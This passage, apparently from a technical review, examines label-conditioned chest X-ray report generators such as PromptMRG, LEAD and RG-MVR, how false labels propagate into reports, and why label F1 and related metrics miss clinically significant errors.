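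Label F1 fell from 0.476 to 0.211. The five other generators tested on both datasets also lost more than half of their scores, and the best of them reached 0.180. The conditioned system still scored highest, but conditioning did not make it robust to a change of hospital. This is expected because the classifier was trained on the same Boston images and reports as the decoder. The two test sets also contain different mixes of findings, so some of the drop may not reflect poorer image reading.

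### An earlier design that re-reads the draft

Before PromptMRG, *Automated Generation of Accurate & Fluent Medical X-ray Reports* (Nguyen, Nie and colleagues, 2021) described a system that also passes disease states to a decoder. It consists of a classifier, a generator and an interpreter. The classifier uses the X-rays, from several angles if available, and the patient's clinical history. A history of cough and shortness of breath, for example, can make it more likely to predict pneumonia.

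For each disease, the generator receives the sum of three vectors, which represent the disease's name, its state, and details from the image and the history. As in PromptMRG, the state is the true one during training and the predicted one afterwards, but here the predicted state is a blend. If the classifier gives edema a 70% probability of being positive and a 30% probability of being uncertain, the generator receives 70% of the "positive" vector plus 30% of the "uncertain" vector. PromptMRG would reduce this prediction to "positive". The blend preserves the classifier's uncertainty, but the generator was trained only on pure states, not on turning a blend into a suitably hedged sentence.

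Nguyen and colleagues found that drafts often drifted away from the classifier's output. They therefore added the interpreter, a text classifier that has learned from human-written reports to recognize disease states. It reads the draft and predicts the states again. If these differ from the true labels, the total loss rises, and training adjusts the generator:

L = L_classifier + L_generator + L_interpreter.

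The training procedure cannot trace an error back through the choice of a definite word, because that choice is all-or-nothing. The generator therefore passes the interpreter a weighted average of all the possible words at each position. Other researchers avoid this problem by using reinforcement learning to reward drafts whose labels match the reference. The interpreter needs the true labels for its comparison, so it can improve the generator during training but cannot correct a draft for a new patient.

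In *EIR*, Sun, Ji and colleagues (2025) reused all three parts but changed what goes into them. Their system uses an image encoder pretrained on medical images, adds a graph of findings from similar patients' reports, and combines the sources through attention layers instead of summing them as Nguyen and colleagues did. They report a label F1 of 0.443 on MIMIC-CXR, compared with 0.407 for the original design.

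The true gain is probably smaller. The 0.443 is the harmonic mean of the system's overall precision (0.450) and recall (0.437). The same calculation for the original design (precision 0.448, recall 0.399) gives 0.422, not 0.407, so the two F1 scores seem to use different averages. With the same calculation for both, the improvement is 0.021, and nearly all of it comes from recall.

Sun and colleagues also report results with and without the interpreter, but only for word overlap. In the original design, adding the clinical history raised BLEU-4 on MIMIC-CXR from 0.144 to 0.223, and adding the interpreter raised it to 0.224. On the smaller Indiana dataset, the interpreter raised the score more, from 0.217 to 0.235. Word overlap is a poor test of a component meant to correct diagnoses, but these figures suggest that much of the design's success came from the clinical history, which most competing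 systems did not use.

### Variants from 2025 and 2026

Later systems pass labels to many kinds of generator. *RaDialog* (2023) gives a large language model both structured findings and image features, and *LaB-RAG* (2024) puts predicted labels and retrieved reports in the prompt of a general language model. More recent variants mostly change how the classifier predicts diseases or how those predictions interact with the image.

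PromptMRG supplies the labels alongside the image features without changing those features. Rahman and Farias added a "position-aware gate" that uses the predicted states to adjust each patch. The gate compares each finding's state with all 49 patches, and a small network then calculates one number between 0 and 1 for each patch. The decoder receives the patch's features multiplied by this number. For instance, a predicted effusion could leave the patches at the bottom of the lungs at nearly full strength and weaken others. No one has to mark where diseases are in the training images. The gate also uses predicted states during training, so it is trained on inputs that include the classifier's errors, while the prompts still contain the true states.

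The same paper adds a training objective that makes the decoder's internal states more alike for patients who share at least one positive finding. The paper acknowledges that this criterion is loose. Two patients whose only shared finding is a pacemaker would count as similar.

The baseline, PromptMRG with a gate that treats all positions alike, scored 0.484. The position-aware gate alone raised this to 0.491, the new objective alone to 0.495, and both together to 0.502. A gate that ignores position but has as many parameters as the position-aware one scored 0.483, so the extra parameters do not explain the improvement. But each gain is small, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. On the Indiana images, the combined system scored 0.226, only slightly above PromptMRG's 0.211.

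*Graph-Augmented Topological Internalization with Dual-Stream Classifiers for Medical Report Generation* (Tang, Sima and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the classifier that produces the prompts. Diseases often occur together, for example an enlarged heart with pleural effusion. The system counts how often each pair of findings appears in the training reports, keeps the strongest 10% of links, and uses the resulting graph to set the classifier's parameters. A second classifier, which only decides between present and absent, helps train the shared features. Its loss gives less weight to easy negative cases and limits the influence of examples that may be mislabeled.

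The paper's main table gives the new system a label F1 of 0.561, against 0.469 for the authors' own run of PromptMRG. These scores aren't comparable, because the 0.561 is a micro average and the 0.469 cannot be. A micro-averaged F1 always lies between precision and recall, and 0.469 is lower than both PromptMRG's precision (0.503) and its recall (0.493). The supplement gives the new system's per-report average as 0.477, practically the same as the 0.476 that Jin and colleagues reported for PromptMRG in 2023.

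Simply choosing a better cut-off for calling a finding positive produced more than half of the improvement over the paper's own baseline, raising the per-report average from 0.433 to 0.459. The remaining components brought it to 0.477. With the graph, however, the classifier became worse at detecting fractures in patients with several abnormalities, since fractures have little to do with the patients' other diseases.

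*A Disease-Aware Dual-Stage Framework for Chest X-ray Report Generation* (Wu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) relies even less on explicit labels. In the first stage, the system learns 14 vectors, one for each disease category, and uses them to gather evidence from the image patches. In the second, it merges these vectors with the image summary into a single vector, which it gives to the language model Phi-4 along with the patches. The predicted disease scores also influence the text by helping to select one similar patient, whose report goes into the prompt as an example.

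The paper tests its components only with text-overlap metrics. On CheXpert Plus, a Stanford dataset, the disease vectors raised BLEU-4 from 0.114 to 0.122, and the example report raised it further to 0.133. PromptMRG's label F1 rose while its BLEU-4 fell, so we can't tell from these gains whether the disease vectors made the diagnoses more accurate.

### Comparison with models that receive no labels

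Since 2023, generators without any label input have also improved. MambaXray-VL, for example, combines an image encoder pretrained on X-rays with the language model Llama 2. Token-Mixer, a smaller system, places image and text features in a common space. Yang et al. and Wu et al. both list such models alongside conditioned ones, all tested on the same 11,562 images from CheXpert Plus.

| System | Disease predictions reach the decoder | Label F1 in Yang and colleagues | Label F1 in Wu and colleagues |
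|---|---|---|---|
| PromptMRG | Yes | 0.281 | 0.281 |
| Token-Mixer | No | 0.288 | 0.288 |
| MambaXray-VL | No | 0.294 | 0.335 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | No | 0.274 | – |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with labels as text | Yes | 0.291 | – |
| LEAD | Yes | 0.346 | – |
| Dual-stage framework | Yes | – | 0.361 |

The top system in each paper is conditioned, but PromptMRG, which is also conditioned, has fallen behind both unconditioned specialists. Comparing whole systems reveals little about the effect of conditioning, because their image encoders, language models and training also differ. The scores are not very reliable either. MambaXray-VL scores 0.041 lower when Yang and colleagues run it themselves, a drop larger than the dual-stage framework's lead over it. Wu and colleagues list an F1 of 0.281 for PromptMRG, with a precision of 0.258 and a recall of 0.265. An average F1 cannot normally exceed the midpoint of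 average precision and recall, here about 0.26, so at least one of the three numbers is wrong or was calculated differently.

Results on MIMIC-CXR are even harder to compare because the papers used different labelers. Yang and colleagues used the rule-based CheXpert labeler and report a macro average of 0.283 for LEAD and 0.268 for MambaXray-VL. Both are well below the 0.381 for PromptMRG from Jin and colleagues, who used CheXbert. R2Gen, an older generator, scores 0.201 in one paper and 0.151 in the other.

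The experiments with Qwen3-VL-8B, a recent vision-language model, are more informative because the underlying model stays the same. When Yang and colleagues added the predicted positive labels to the prompt as text, label F1 rose from 0.274 to 0.291, a much smaller gain than the 0.074 from the first prompts in PromptMRG. The datasets and averages differ, but the way Qwen was trained and prompted may also explain the smaller effect. It was trained with predicted labels, including wrong ones, so it could have learned that they are not always right. Its prompt also left out negative and uncertain findings.

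LEAD, the paper's own method, brings the disease signal into every layer of the language model instead of placing it only at the start. It takes the internal features of each of the 14 disease classifiers and multiplies them by the predicted probability of the disease, so that diseases judged unlikely contribute little. A separate small network adapts the combined signal to each layer. A gate then controls how much of it to add at each word:

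h′ = h + α · W(g ⊙ m).

Here h is the model's internal state at that word, m is the disease signal, and g is a list of gate values between 0 and 1 that multiply m entry by entry. W and α are learned during training. The gate can let more of the signal through at a word about the heart than at a word that only serves a grammatical role.

This raised label F1 to 0.346. The gain depends on combining particular parts, since the score was only 0.281 when all layers shared one adapting network and 0.279 without the gate. It also depends on the model's size. LEAD added 0.072 to the score of the model with 8 billion parameters, but only 0.012 with 4 billion and 0.006 with 2 billion, and only the largest model's gain was statistically significant. The large gain therefore needs replication before it can count as a general effect of conditioning. No language model in the paper's comparison has more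 than 8 billion parameters, so the paper doesn't show how much a far larger model would gain.

Other measures of correctness improved less. GREEN, a metric that compares findings and takes clinically significant errors into account, rose 12%, from 0.210 to 0.235, while label F1 rose 26%. One of the paper's examples suggests a reason. The unconditioned model missed a patient's pulmonary edema but correctly mentioned several compressed vertebrae. LEAD's draft included the edema but omitted the compressed vertebrae and instead reported "no acute osseous abnormalities".

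## Where label conditioning fails

A label-conditioned report can be wrong because the classifier predicts a wrong label or because the generator fails to express a correct one. For example, the classifier may mark edema as positive in a patient with dry lungs, leading the generator to write "mild pulmonary edema". The error can also arise in realization, the step that turns labels into sentences, as when the classifier correctly marks a pleural effusion but the report never mentions it. A better classifier would fix only the first kind of error. Label F1 compares only the finished text with the reference, so it cannot show which step failed.

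### How a false label becomes a fluent sentence

PromptMRG's decoder learns from true labels, which match the report it has to reproduce, so it has little reason to check them against the image. In effect, it learns that

p(report describes edema | edema label is positive) ≈ 1.

When a classifier labels a new patient positive for a disease, the probability that the patient has it is the classifier's precision. If half of the positive edema labels are false, the decoder will still describe edema in nearly all of the patients labeled positive, when it should describe it in only about half and use the image to decide which ones. Because radiologists tend to state a finding's severity and location, the decoder is also likely to give both for a disease the patient doesn't have.

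Training on predicted labels, as with Qwen3-VL-8B, lets a generator learn how often those labels are wrong, but it may then also give less weight to the correct ones.

An older design depended even more on its classifier. In *Rethinking Medical Report Generation*, Wang, Lin and Dong (2023) trained a classifier to decide only whether an X-ray shows any abnormality. Images classified as normal go to a generator trained only on normal reports, and the others go to a generator trained on reports with at least one disease. If the classifier misses a disease, the image therefore goes to a generator whose training data contained no descriptions of disease. Wang and colleagues acknowledge these false negatives but leave them outside the scope of the paper.

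### Lowering the accuracy of the labels

Researchers deliberately corrupted labels in two experiments. In *Medical Report Generation Is A Multi-label Classification Problem*, Fan, Yang and colleagues (2024) gave a generator keywords from a list of 27 organs and findings, such as "pleural" and "effusion". They randomly corrupted the true keywords until 90%, 80% or 70% were correct, and trained a generator on each version.

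On the Indiana dataset, IU X-Ray, BLEU-4 fell from 0.292 with the true keywords to 0.133 with keywords that were 70% accurate. On the Boston dataset, MIMIC-CXR, it fell from 0.134 to 0.083. The paper lists scores of 0.165 and 0.103 for R2Gen, an older generator without labels. Labels may therefore do more harm than good when three in ten keywords are wrong, although the two systems also differ in other ways. In one example, the generator described an abnormal spine when it had the true keywords, but called the bones normal when keyword accuracy was 80%.

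The experiment may understate the harm from false labels in a system like PromptMRG, because these generators could learn during training that their keywords were unreliable, while a generator trained on true labels could not. The experiment also measured only word overlap, which is a weak measure of whether diagnoses are correct.

The paper's headline scores come from the version with 100% accurate keywords, which were taken from the reference report. The competing systems were not given these keywords. The keywords also reveal more than a diagnosis, because they mark any subject the report mentions, even one it rules out. "Effusion", for example, also applies to "no pleural effusion". The generator therefore receives the radiologist's choice of topics, which even a perfect reading of the image could not fully supply.

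The paper's real classifier labeled 89% of keywords correctly on the Indiana data and 90% on the Boston data, but its F1 was only 0.19 and 0.21. This gap is possible because most keywords do not apply to a given report. If a report mentions 3 of the 27 keywords, a classifier that marks every keyword absent is right on 24 of them, for an accuracy of 0.89, but its F1 is 0. Random errors lower F1 less at the same accuracy. Flipping each label with 10% probability keeps an average of 2.7 of the 3 true keywords and adds 2.4 false ones, for an F1 of about 0.67. The simulated labels with 90% accuracy were therefore probably much better than the real classifier's. The paper gives no text scores for a generator that uses the real classifier.

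In *CliQ-RRG*, Raghaw, Dar and colleagues (2026) instead corrupted only the disease labels used during training to determine which images and reports count as similar. The system learns to give similar images and reports similar internal representations. It drafts a report, adds related facts from a medical knowledge graph, and uses a language model to turn the result into questions with yes-or-no answers.

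| Labels corrupted during training | Classifier F1 | BLEU-4 of the report | RadGraph F1 of the questions and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.505 | 0.283 | 0.325 |
| 10% | 0.481 | 0.271 | 0.314 |
| 20% | 0.446 | 0.252 | 0.291 |
| 30% | 0.402 | 0.221 | 0.256 |

At 30% corruption, all three scores were about a fifth lower, which shows that poor training labels damage the whole system. Raghaw and colleagues corrupted labels only during training, so the experiment did not test how a finished system responds to a wrong prediction for a new patient. It also cannot separate the effects of worse predictions and worse image features, because the classifier and the decoder use the same features.

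Even without corruption, the classifier's F1 was only 0.549 for positive findings and 0.395 for uncertain ones. Yet a senior radiologist compared 500 of the system's question-answer pairs with the reference reports and found a hallucination in only two. That is hard to reconcile with the label F1 of 0.639 for this kind of output, which implies many false or missing positives. Part of the explanation may be that a reviewer who sees one question at a time has little chance to notice a finding that no question covers.

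### A test at an outside hospital

Moving a trained system to another hospital exposes it to many false label predictions, even without artificial noise. PromptMRG's label F1, for example, fell by more than half from Boston to Indiana. *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of such a loss disappears when the generator receives the correct labels.

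RG-MVR also gives its decoder disease states as symbols and uses reports retrieved from the Boston data. Its classifier first predicts whether a report would mention a finding and then whether the finding is positive, negative or uncertain. On the Boston test images, its label F1 was 0.483. The outside test used 22 chest examinations from Xinhua Hospital, affiliated with Dalian University in China. The system wrote each report once with its own predicted labels and once with labels derived from the reference report. The counts below are calculated from the paper's error rates, which also imply that the 22 references contain 23 positive labels.

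| Labels given to the generator | Positive labels in the drafts | Of these, also in the reference | Label F1 | Complete RadGraph F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 24 | 3 | 0.071 | 0.082 |
| Reference-derived | 19 | 14 | 0.462 | 0.080 |

Using the correct labels raised label F1 more than sixfold, so the classifier's wrong predictions probably caused much of the failure. The test does not show why the classifier did so badly, but the X-ray equipment, the patients and the hospital's reporting habits may all have contributed.

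Even with correct labels, the drafts lacked 9 of the 23 positive findings and contained 5 that were not in the reference. Complete RadGraph F1, which requires matching words, types and relations, did not improve. Correct disease names were evidently not enough to make the descriptions match, partly because labels omit details such as location. Differences in phrasing between the two hospitals could also keep the F1 score low.

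Two physicians reviewed the drafts RG-MVR generated with predicted labels and drafts from a simpler baseline model. They found at least one incorrect or unsupported statement in 20 of RG-MVR's 22 reports and in all 22 of the baseline's. But fewer of RG-MVR's reports contained an unsupported comparison with an earlier examination (9, against 20 for the baseline) or an unsupported statement about a device or procedure (7, against 15).

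The order reversed on label F1, where the baseline scored 0.099 and RG-MVR scored 0.071. The baseline matched one more positive label than RG-MVR, but it produced 49 false positives, compared with 21 for RG-MVR.

All these figures are very uncertain. With only 22 examinations, the 95% confidence interval for RG-MVR's label F1 runs from 0 to 0.155 and overlaps widely with the baseline's. The improvement from reference-derived labels was statistically significant, but it comes from a single hospital.

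The physicians' review is weaker evidence. Fan, Wang and colleagues could not confirm which files the physicians had seen, and they matched the text afterwards to work out which model had written each report. The review was not a formal blinded study with the reports in random order. The two physicians' free-text notes on missed findings were identical in 21 of 22 cases, which would be surprising if they had worked independently. The review is therefore a better guide to the kinds of errors such systems make than to how often they make them.

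### Measuring whether the text follows the labels

To study realization on its own, researchers can compare the text with the labels that the generator received instead of with the reference. Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *From Sampled Evidence to Radiology Reports*, use two measures for this:

retention = requested positives that appear in the text / all requested positives

insertion = positives in the text that nobody requested / all positives in the text

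Suppose the generator receives positive labels for cardiomegaly, edema, effusion and atelectasis, but its report describes the first three and pneumonia. Three of the four labeled findings appear in the report, so retention is 0.75. One of the report's four findings was not in the labels, so insertion is 0.25. Neither measure shows whether the patient has any of these conditions.

Zhao and colleagues had 13 report generators write 32 drafts for each X-ray. For each of 14 findings, they estimated its probability from the share of drafts that reported it and the output of an image classifier. A decision rule then turned these probabilities into a list of requested findings.

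The realization test used lists based on one generator's drafts. Qwen3-VL-8B, trained for this task, wrote a report from each list and the image features. As an alternative, a search program retrieved the training report whose labels most closely matched the list. CheXbert then extracted the labels from the resulting text, so CheXbert's extraction errors also count as failures to follow the list.

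The decision rule was designed to achieve either a high macro-averaged or micro-averaged label F1. The table shows the results when the rule could combine findings freely.

| Images | Score the rule aimed for | Findings requested per image | Retention, written reports | Retention, retrieved reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indiana | Macro-F1 | 9.6 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Indiana | Micro-F1 | 1.2 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
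| Boston | Macro-F1 | 2.5 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Boston | Micro-F1 | 2.0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

On the Indiana images, the same model realized about 35% of the requested findings under the macro-F1 rule and 87% under the other rule. The macro-F1 rule produced much longer lists, with nearly ten findings per image, but most Indiana patients are healthy and hardly any real report has that many positive categories. The rule also doesn't prevent contradictions, so a list could combine several diseases with "no finding". When the rule was restricted to combinations that occurred in one of the 32 drafts, it requested 1.2 findings per image, and the reports retained 86% of them. Low retention can therefore result as much from impossible requests as from a poor report generator.

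### Why tuning for macro-F1 adds findings

The long lists follow from how F1 works. The formula 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) is the same as

F1 = 2 × true positives / (predicted positives + actual positives).

Suppose a patient has a finding with probability p. Marking the finding as positive increases the numerator by 2p on average and the denominator by 1. This raises F1 whenever 2p is greater than the current F1, so the best cut-off is approximately

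p > F1 / 2.

To maximize F1, a system that recognizes a finding with an F1 of 0.8 should report it only when its probability is above 0.40. With an F1 of 0.1, the cut-off falls to 0.05. With an F1 close to zero, the system should report the finding for almost any patient, because further false positives can hardly lower the score.

Macro-F1 averages a separate F1 for each finding, so each finding has its own cut-off. Micro-F1 pools all findings, so they share one cut-off, which the common findings keep well above zero.

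Several findings are very rare in the Indiana data, such as pneumothorax (0.4% of training reports) and edema (1.3%). For each of the 13 generators, the macro-F1 rule chose cut-offs below 0.00000001 for between 1 and 11 findings, in effect requesting them for nearly every patient. When the rule no longer had to choose a combination from an existing draft, the average number of findings per image rose from 1.13 to 9.82. Only 3% to 9% of the added positives were correct, yet macro-F1 rose by 0.044 on average, while micro-F1 fell by 0.221. The effect was much milder on the Boston images, where the number of findings rose from 2.03 to 2.65.

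A higher macro-F1 is thus no proof of better diagnosis. A simple check is the always-positive baseline, which assigns all 14 categories to every patient. For a finding that a share π of patients have, its precision is π and its recall is 1, so

F1 = 2π / (1 + π).

Always reporting a finding with a prevalence of 1% gives an F1 of only 0.02, but never reporting it gives 0. The always-positive baseline reaches a macro-F1 of 0.217 on the Boston images and 0.121 on the Indiana images. Zhao and colleagues compared this baseline with a rule that reports a finding if enough of the 32 drafts contain it, with the required number tuned for macro-F1. The rule beat the baseline for all 13 generators on the Boston images, but for only 6 on the Indiana images.

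The metric used for the two-generator system from 2023 has the same weakness. Wang and colleagues combined the share of diseased patients whose draft named at least one correct disease with the variety of diseases named across all drafts. Sending every image to the disease generator scored 0.196, slightly above the full system's 0.190, even though this setup could never write a normal report.

Micro-F1 can favor the opposite extreme, answering "no finding" for every patient. With a simple majority vote among the drafts, 6 of the 13 generators got the same scores on the Indiana images as this strategy would. Their micro-F1 was 0.592, but their macro-F1 was 0.055, less than half that of the always-positive baseline. A label F1 from a mostly healthy population therefore means little without the scores of both trivial strategies for comparison.

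### When the text drops a requested finding

When a report omits a label it was given, it may be dropping a correct diagnosis or removing a mistake, and only a comparison with the reference shows which. On the Boston images, the reports written from the macro-F1 lists left out 488 false positives and 215 true positives. They also added 47 false findings and 20 true ones. Micro-F1 barely changed, from 0.631 for the lists to 0.633 for the reports.

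Omitting findings at random would have lowered F1, but F1 stayed nearly constant, so the model mostly omitted incorrect ones. It may have used the image features to reject findings on the list, or learned which combinations of findings are unusual. The reports still left out 215 correct findings that were on the lists, which the F1 score doesn't show.

On the Indiana images, the text left out 2,448 false positives and 345 true positives. Most of the omissions were again justified, but micro-F1 fell from 0.179 to 0.081. Many of the lost true positives were probably "no finding" labels, which a report cannot receive if it describes a disease.

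High retention does not guarantee that reports are correct either. For one set of lists, the retrieved Indiana reports contained every requested finding and no others. Because they also reproduced the lists' errors, their macro-F1 was 0.121, the same as for the always-positive baseline.

The Boston results also include GREEN, which accounts for clinically significant errors. The first two rows below are for drafts by Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose 32 drafts supplied the lists. Qwen3-VL-8B wrote the other reports from those lists.

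| Report | Macro-F1 of the list | Retention | Macro-F1 of the text | GREEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary single draft | – | – | 0.353 | 0.487 |
| Draft that shares the most words with the others | – | – | 0.373 | 0.498 |
| From a list tuned for macro-F1, combination taken from a draft | 0.472 | 0.892 | 0.457 | 0.489 |
| From a list tuned for macro-F1, free combination | 0.503 | 0.796 | 0.494 | 0.481 |
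| From a list tuned for micro-F1, free combination | 0.463 | 0.898 | 0.442 | 0.482 |

The free macro-F1 lists and the text generated from them had the highest macro-F1, but retention and the GREEN score were the lowest. The draft that shares the most words with the others had the highest GREEN score, although its macro-F1 was 0.12 lower. The differences in GREEN are small and lack confidence intervals, so they do not prove that the conditioned reports were worse. But a gain of 0.14 in macro-F1 over the ordinary draft brought no visible gain in GREEN.

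Evaluating a label-conditioned system therefore requires measuring three things separately: whether the predicted labels are accurate, whether the text agrees with them, and how good the finished report is by a standard that covers more than the labels.

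## What a label match cannot check

Suppose a radiologist writes "small left pleural effusion, unchanged" and a model drafts "large right pleural effusion, new". A labeler marks pleural effusion as positive in both texts and finds no other category, so label F1 is 1. But the draft is wrong about how much fluid there is, which side it is on, and whether it is new. A doctor may want to drain a large new effusion, while a small, unchanged one may need no treatment.

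A better classifier would not prevent this error, because the label is already correct. Correct labels also did not improve RadGraph F1 in the outside test of RG-MVR.

### Errors that leave the score unchanged

Each draft in this table has a label F1 of 1 under the usual scoring, in which only positive labels count.

| What differs | Reference | Draft |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Mildly enlarged heart | Severely enlarged heart |
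| Side | Left rib fractures | Right rib fractures |
| Location | Consolidation in the upper lobe | Consolidation in the lower lobe |
| Change over time | Edema has improved | Edema has worsened |
| Devices | Breathing tube too deep, feeding tube in place | Breathing tube in good position |
| Disease outside the list | Pleural effusion, free air under the diaphragm | Pleural effusion |
| Contradiction | Right pleural effusion | No pleural effusion. Right pleural effusion |
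| Recommendation | Lung nodule, CT advised | Lung nodule |
| Absent or not mentioned | Edema, no pneumothorax | Edema |

Comparisons with earlier images are common. *A Review of Longitudinal Radiology Report Generation* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 67% of the patients in MIMIC-CXR had several examinations, and that generators without access to earlier examinations often invent references to them. An invented "unchanged since the previous study" doesn't affect label F1. *STRIVE* (2026), which describes a system for writing such comparisons, acknowledges that label scores measure whether a finding is present now, not whether it is getting better or worse.

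The category "support devices" covers all tubes, lines and pacemakers, and it becomes positive as soon as a draft mentions one of them. In *TransXplainRRG* (2026), radiologists found that a model often reported some of a patient's devices but not all. It also made errors in their presence, position or side.

Free air under the diaphragm can mean a perforated bowel, but it has no category of its own. Jain and colleagues explain that a report is positive for "no finding" only if it mentions no abnormality. If free air is the only abnormality, omitting it can therefore turn "no finding" positive and lower the score, but the omission doesn't affect the score if the patient also has an effusion, as in the table.

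The contradictory draft scores 1 because, in the CheXpert labeler's merging rule, one positive mention outweighs any negative ones. The missing "no pneumothorax" does not affect the score because the usual scoring merges "negative" with "not mentioned", although the labeler distinguishes them. *STRIVE* and *Precision Recall Controllable Radiology Report Generation* (2026) handle uncertain findings differently, but both treat a denied finding and an unmentioned one alike.

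This is often harmless, because radiologists leave out many normal findings. In the 650 reports that Fytas and colleagues examined, one radiologist found a statement about pneumothorax in 129 and the other in 141, so about four in five reports did not mention it. But after a doctor inserts a line into a large vein near the lung, "no pneumothorax" may be the most important sentence in the report. If the patient does have a pneumothorax, a draft that denies it loses no more points than one that omits it.

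### A test with deliberate errors

*ReEvalMed* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested nine metrics on 400 pairs of texts. A language model rewrote radiologists' reports, changing one aspect at a time, and clinicians checked the results. Half of the edits were clinically significant, such as changing a 3 cm mass to a 9 cm one, and half were harmless, such as rewording "a left retrocardiac opacity" as "an opacity behind the heart on the left side". A good metric gives low scores to the significant edits and high scores to the harmless ones.

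The table shows CheXbert's label score out of 100. Each figure is an average over ten pairs, except in the last row. Li and colleagues counted agreement on all four label states, so this version of the score can distinguish "absent" from "not mentioned".

| What the edit changed | Significant edits | Harmless edits |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 99.9 | 95.4 |
| Comparison with earlier images | 96.7 | 94.9 |
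| Severity | 95.4 | 94.6 |
| Size or distance | 94.4 | 95.0 |
| Internal consistency | 85.6 | 84.6 |
| Negation | 69.2 | 83.8 |
| Certainty | 60.3 | 89.7 |
| All edits | 87.7 | 90.4 |

Edits that made a location wrong barely lowered the label score, and they scored higher than edits that harmlessly reworded a location. The score fell clearly when an edit changed a finding's state, for example from absent to present or from possible to definite. Of the nine metrics, it gave these two kinds of significant error the lowest scores, so it handled them best.

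Seven of the nine metrics, including BLEU and RadGraph F1, scored edits with significant errors higher on average than harmless edits; CheXbert and GREEN were the exceptions. But the test put word-overlap metrics at a disadvantage, because Li and colleagues kept much of the surrounding report in the pairs with significant errors and often removed it from the harmless pairs. The pairs with significant errors therefore shared more text, regardless of the error. The overall difference for CheXbert is also small, and the confidence intervals of its two averages overlap.

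### Comparisons with radiologists' judgments

*Radiology Report Expert Evaluation (ReXVal) Dataset* (Yu, Endo and colleagues, 2023) provides the standard data for testing metrics against experts. For each of 50 reports from MIMIC-CXR, the team retrieved the most similar training report by each of four metrics. Six radiologists compared these 200 candidates with the originals and counted significant and insignificant errors in six categories: false findings, missed findings, wrong location, wrong severity, invented comparisons with earlier images, and missing comparisons.

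The candidates are reports that radiologists wrote about other patients. Yu and colleagues wanted texts close enough to the reference for individual errors to stand out, and they caution that the data may not represent much poorer drafts. The radiologists who judged the candidates compared them with the reference text, not with the image.

In *CRIMSON*, Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026) recalculated how well current metrics agree with these counts of significant errors. They also wrote 30 test cases in which three chest radiologists had agreed on how to rank several drafts. *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (November 2026) provides a harder test, in which radiologists judged 970 drafts for 97 examinations against the images themselves. A draft was acceptable if it was right about every finding the radiologist considered relevant, and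 39% of the drafts met this standard.

In the first two numeric columns, 1 means that the metric ranks reports exactly as the radiologists do, and 0 means that the two rankings are unrelated. The ranges cover the four sets of candidates in the 2023 data. BERTScore compares texts by the similarity of a language model's internal representations of their words.

| Metric | Agreement with error counts (Baharoon and colleagues) | Agreement with judgments of the image (*A Clinical Evaluation*) | Expert test cases passed, out of 30 (Baharoon and colleagues) |
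|---|---|---|---|
| CheXbert label score | 0.18 to 0.46 | −0.13 | 8 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.41 to 0.64 | 0.37 | 5 |
| BLEU | 0.13 to 0.52 | 0.27 | 4 |
| BERTScore | 0.46 to 0.58 | 0.47 | 6 |
| GREEN | 0.62 to 0.70 | 0.70 | 10 |
| CRIMSON | 0.61 to 0.71 | – | 30 |

The label score agreed with the error counts less well than RadGraph F1 did in three of the four sets. The exception was the set of candidates chosen for their similar CheXbert output. Against the image, the label score showed a negative relation, but the confidence interval runs from −0.34 to 0.09, so the sign may be due to chance.

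Faulty references explain part of this, since the radiologists also rejected 30 of the 97 original reports. A draft that correctly mentions a finding missing from the reference loses points for it. But GREEN compares drafts with the same references and reached 0.70, so there must be another cause, possibly that label F1 ignores clinical importance. It counts a missed pneumothorax and an invented minor bone change as one error each.

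The November 2026 result comes from one dataset and one generator. The 97 examinations were the ones the radiologists finished in the time available, not a random sample.

The 2023 counts are also noisy. When Li and colleagues compared the six radiologists in pairs, their counts of significant errors correlated at only 0.12 to 0.55, depending on the type of error and the set of candidates. Combining six opinions removes some of this noise, but small differences between metrics on 50 cases mean little. The ranking of the metrics also changes between analyses. The review *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation* names RadCliQ, a combination of four metrics, as the closest to human judgment, but RadCliQ reached only 0.12 to 0.35 in the recalculation by Baharoon and colleagues.

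CRIMSON's 30 out of 30 needs some caution because the same team designed the metric and the test. The metric uses GPT-5.2 to list the abnormal findings in both texts, match them, and check eight attributes of each match, including location, severity and change over time. Every finding has a weight w, from 1 for an emergency to 0 for a harmless change expected at the patient's age. Each significant attribute error adds 0.5 to a penalty E. If the reference contains a single finding and the draft matches it without adding others, the score is

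w / (w + E).

Suppose CRIMSON matches the two effusions from the opening example, gives them a weight of 0.5, and counts the wrong size, side and course as significant errors. The score is then 0.5 / (0.5 + 1.5) = 0.25, whereas label F1 is 1.

### When one labeler trains and grades the system

In many label-conditioned systems, the same labeler produces the labels used to train the classifier, condition the generator during training, and compute the final score. The system can then learn the labeler's mistakes and score higher for repeating them.

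For example, the rule-based CheXpert labeler marks the phrase "pneumonia is completely resolved" as positive. Suppose many training reports contain this phrase.

1. The classifier learns from images of healed lungs that carry a positive pneumonia label.
2. A new patient's pneumonia has also cleared, but the classifier predicts pneumonia.
3. The generator receives this label and writes "right lower lobe pneumonia".
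4. The patient's reference says that the pneumonia has resolved. The labeler marks the reference as positive too, so the false draft counts as a true positive.

A correct draft that said "no pneumonia" would count as a miss. Random labeling errors would mostly add noise to the score, but a consistent error like this one favors the incorrect draft.

These errors are frequent enough to matter. For *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, two experts reviewed 120 MIMIC-CXR images and disputed the label on 71. The original report supported the expert in 61 of these cases, often because the labeler had misread a negation. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022) found that the CheXpert labeler's "no finding" label was right only 64.1% of the time. The label was most reliable for patients aged 18 to 40 and least reliable for the oldest, so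 a system trained on these labels may do worse for older people without the score showing it.

CheXbert handles the resolved pneumonia correctly, but it is not fully independent of the older program, because Smit and colleagues first trained it on that program's output.

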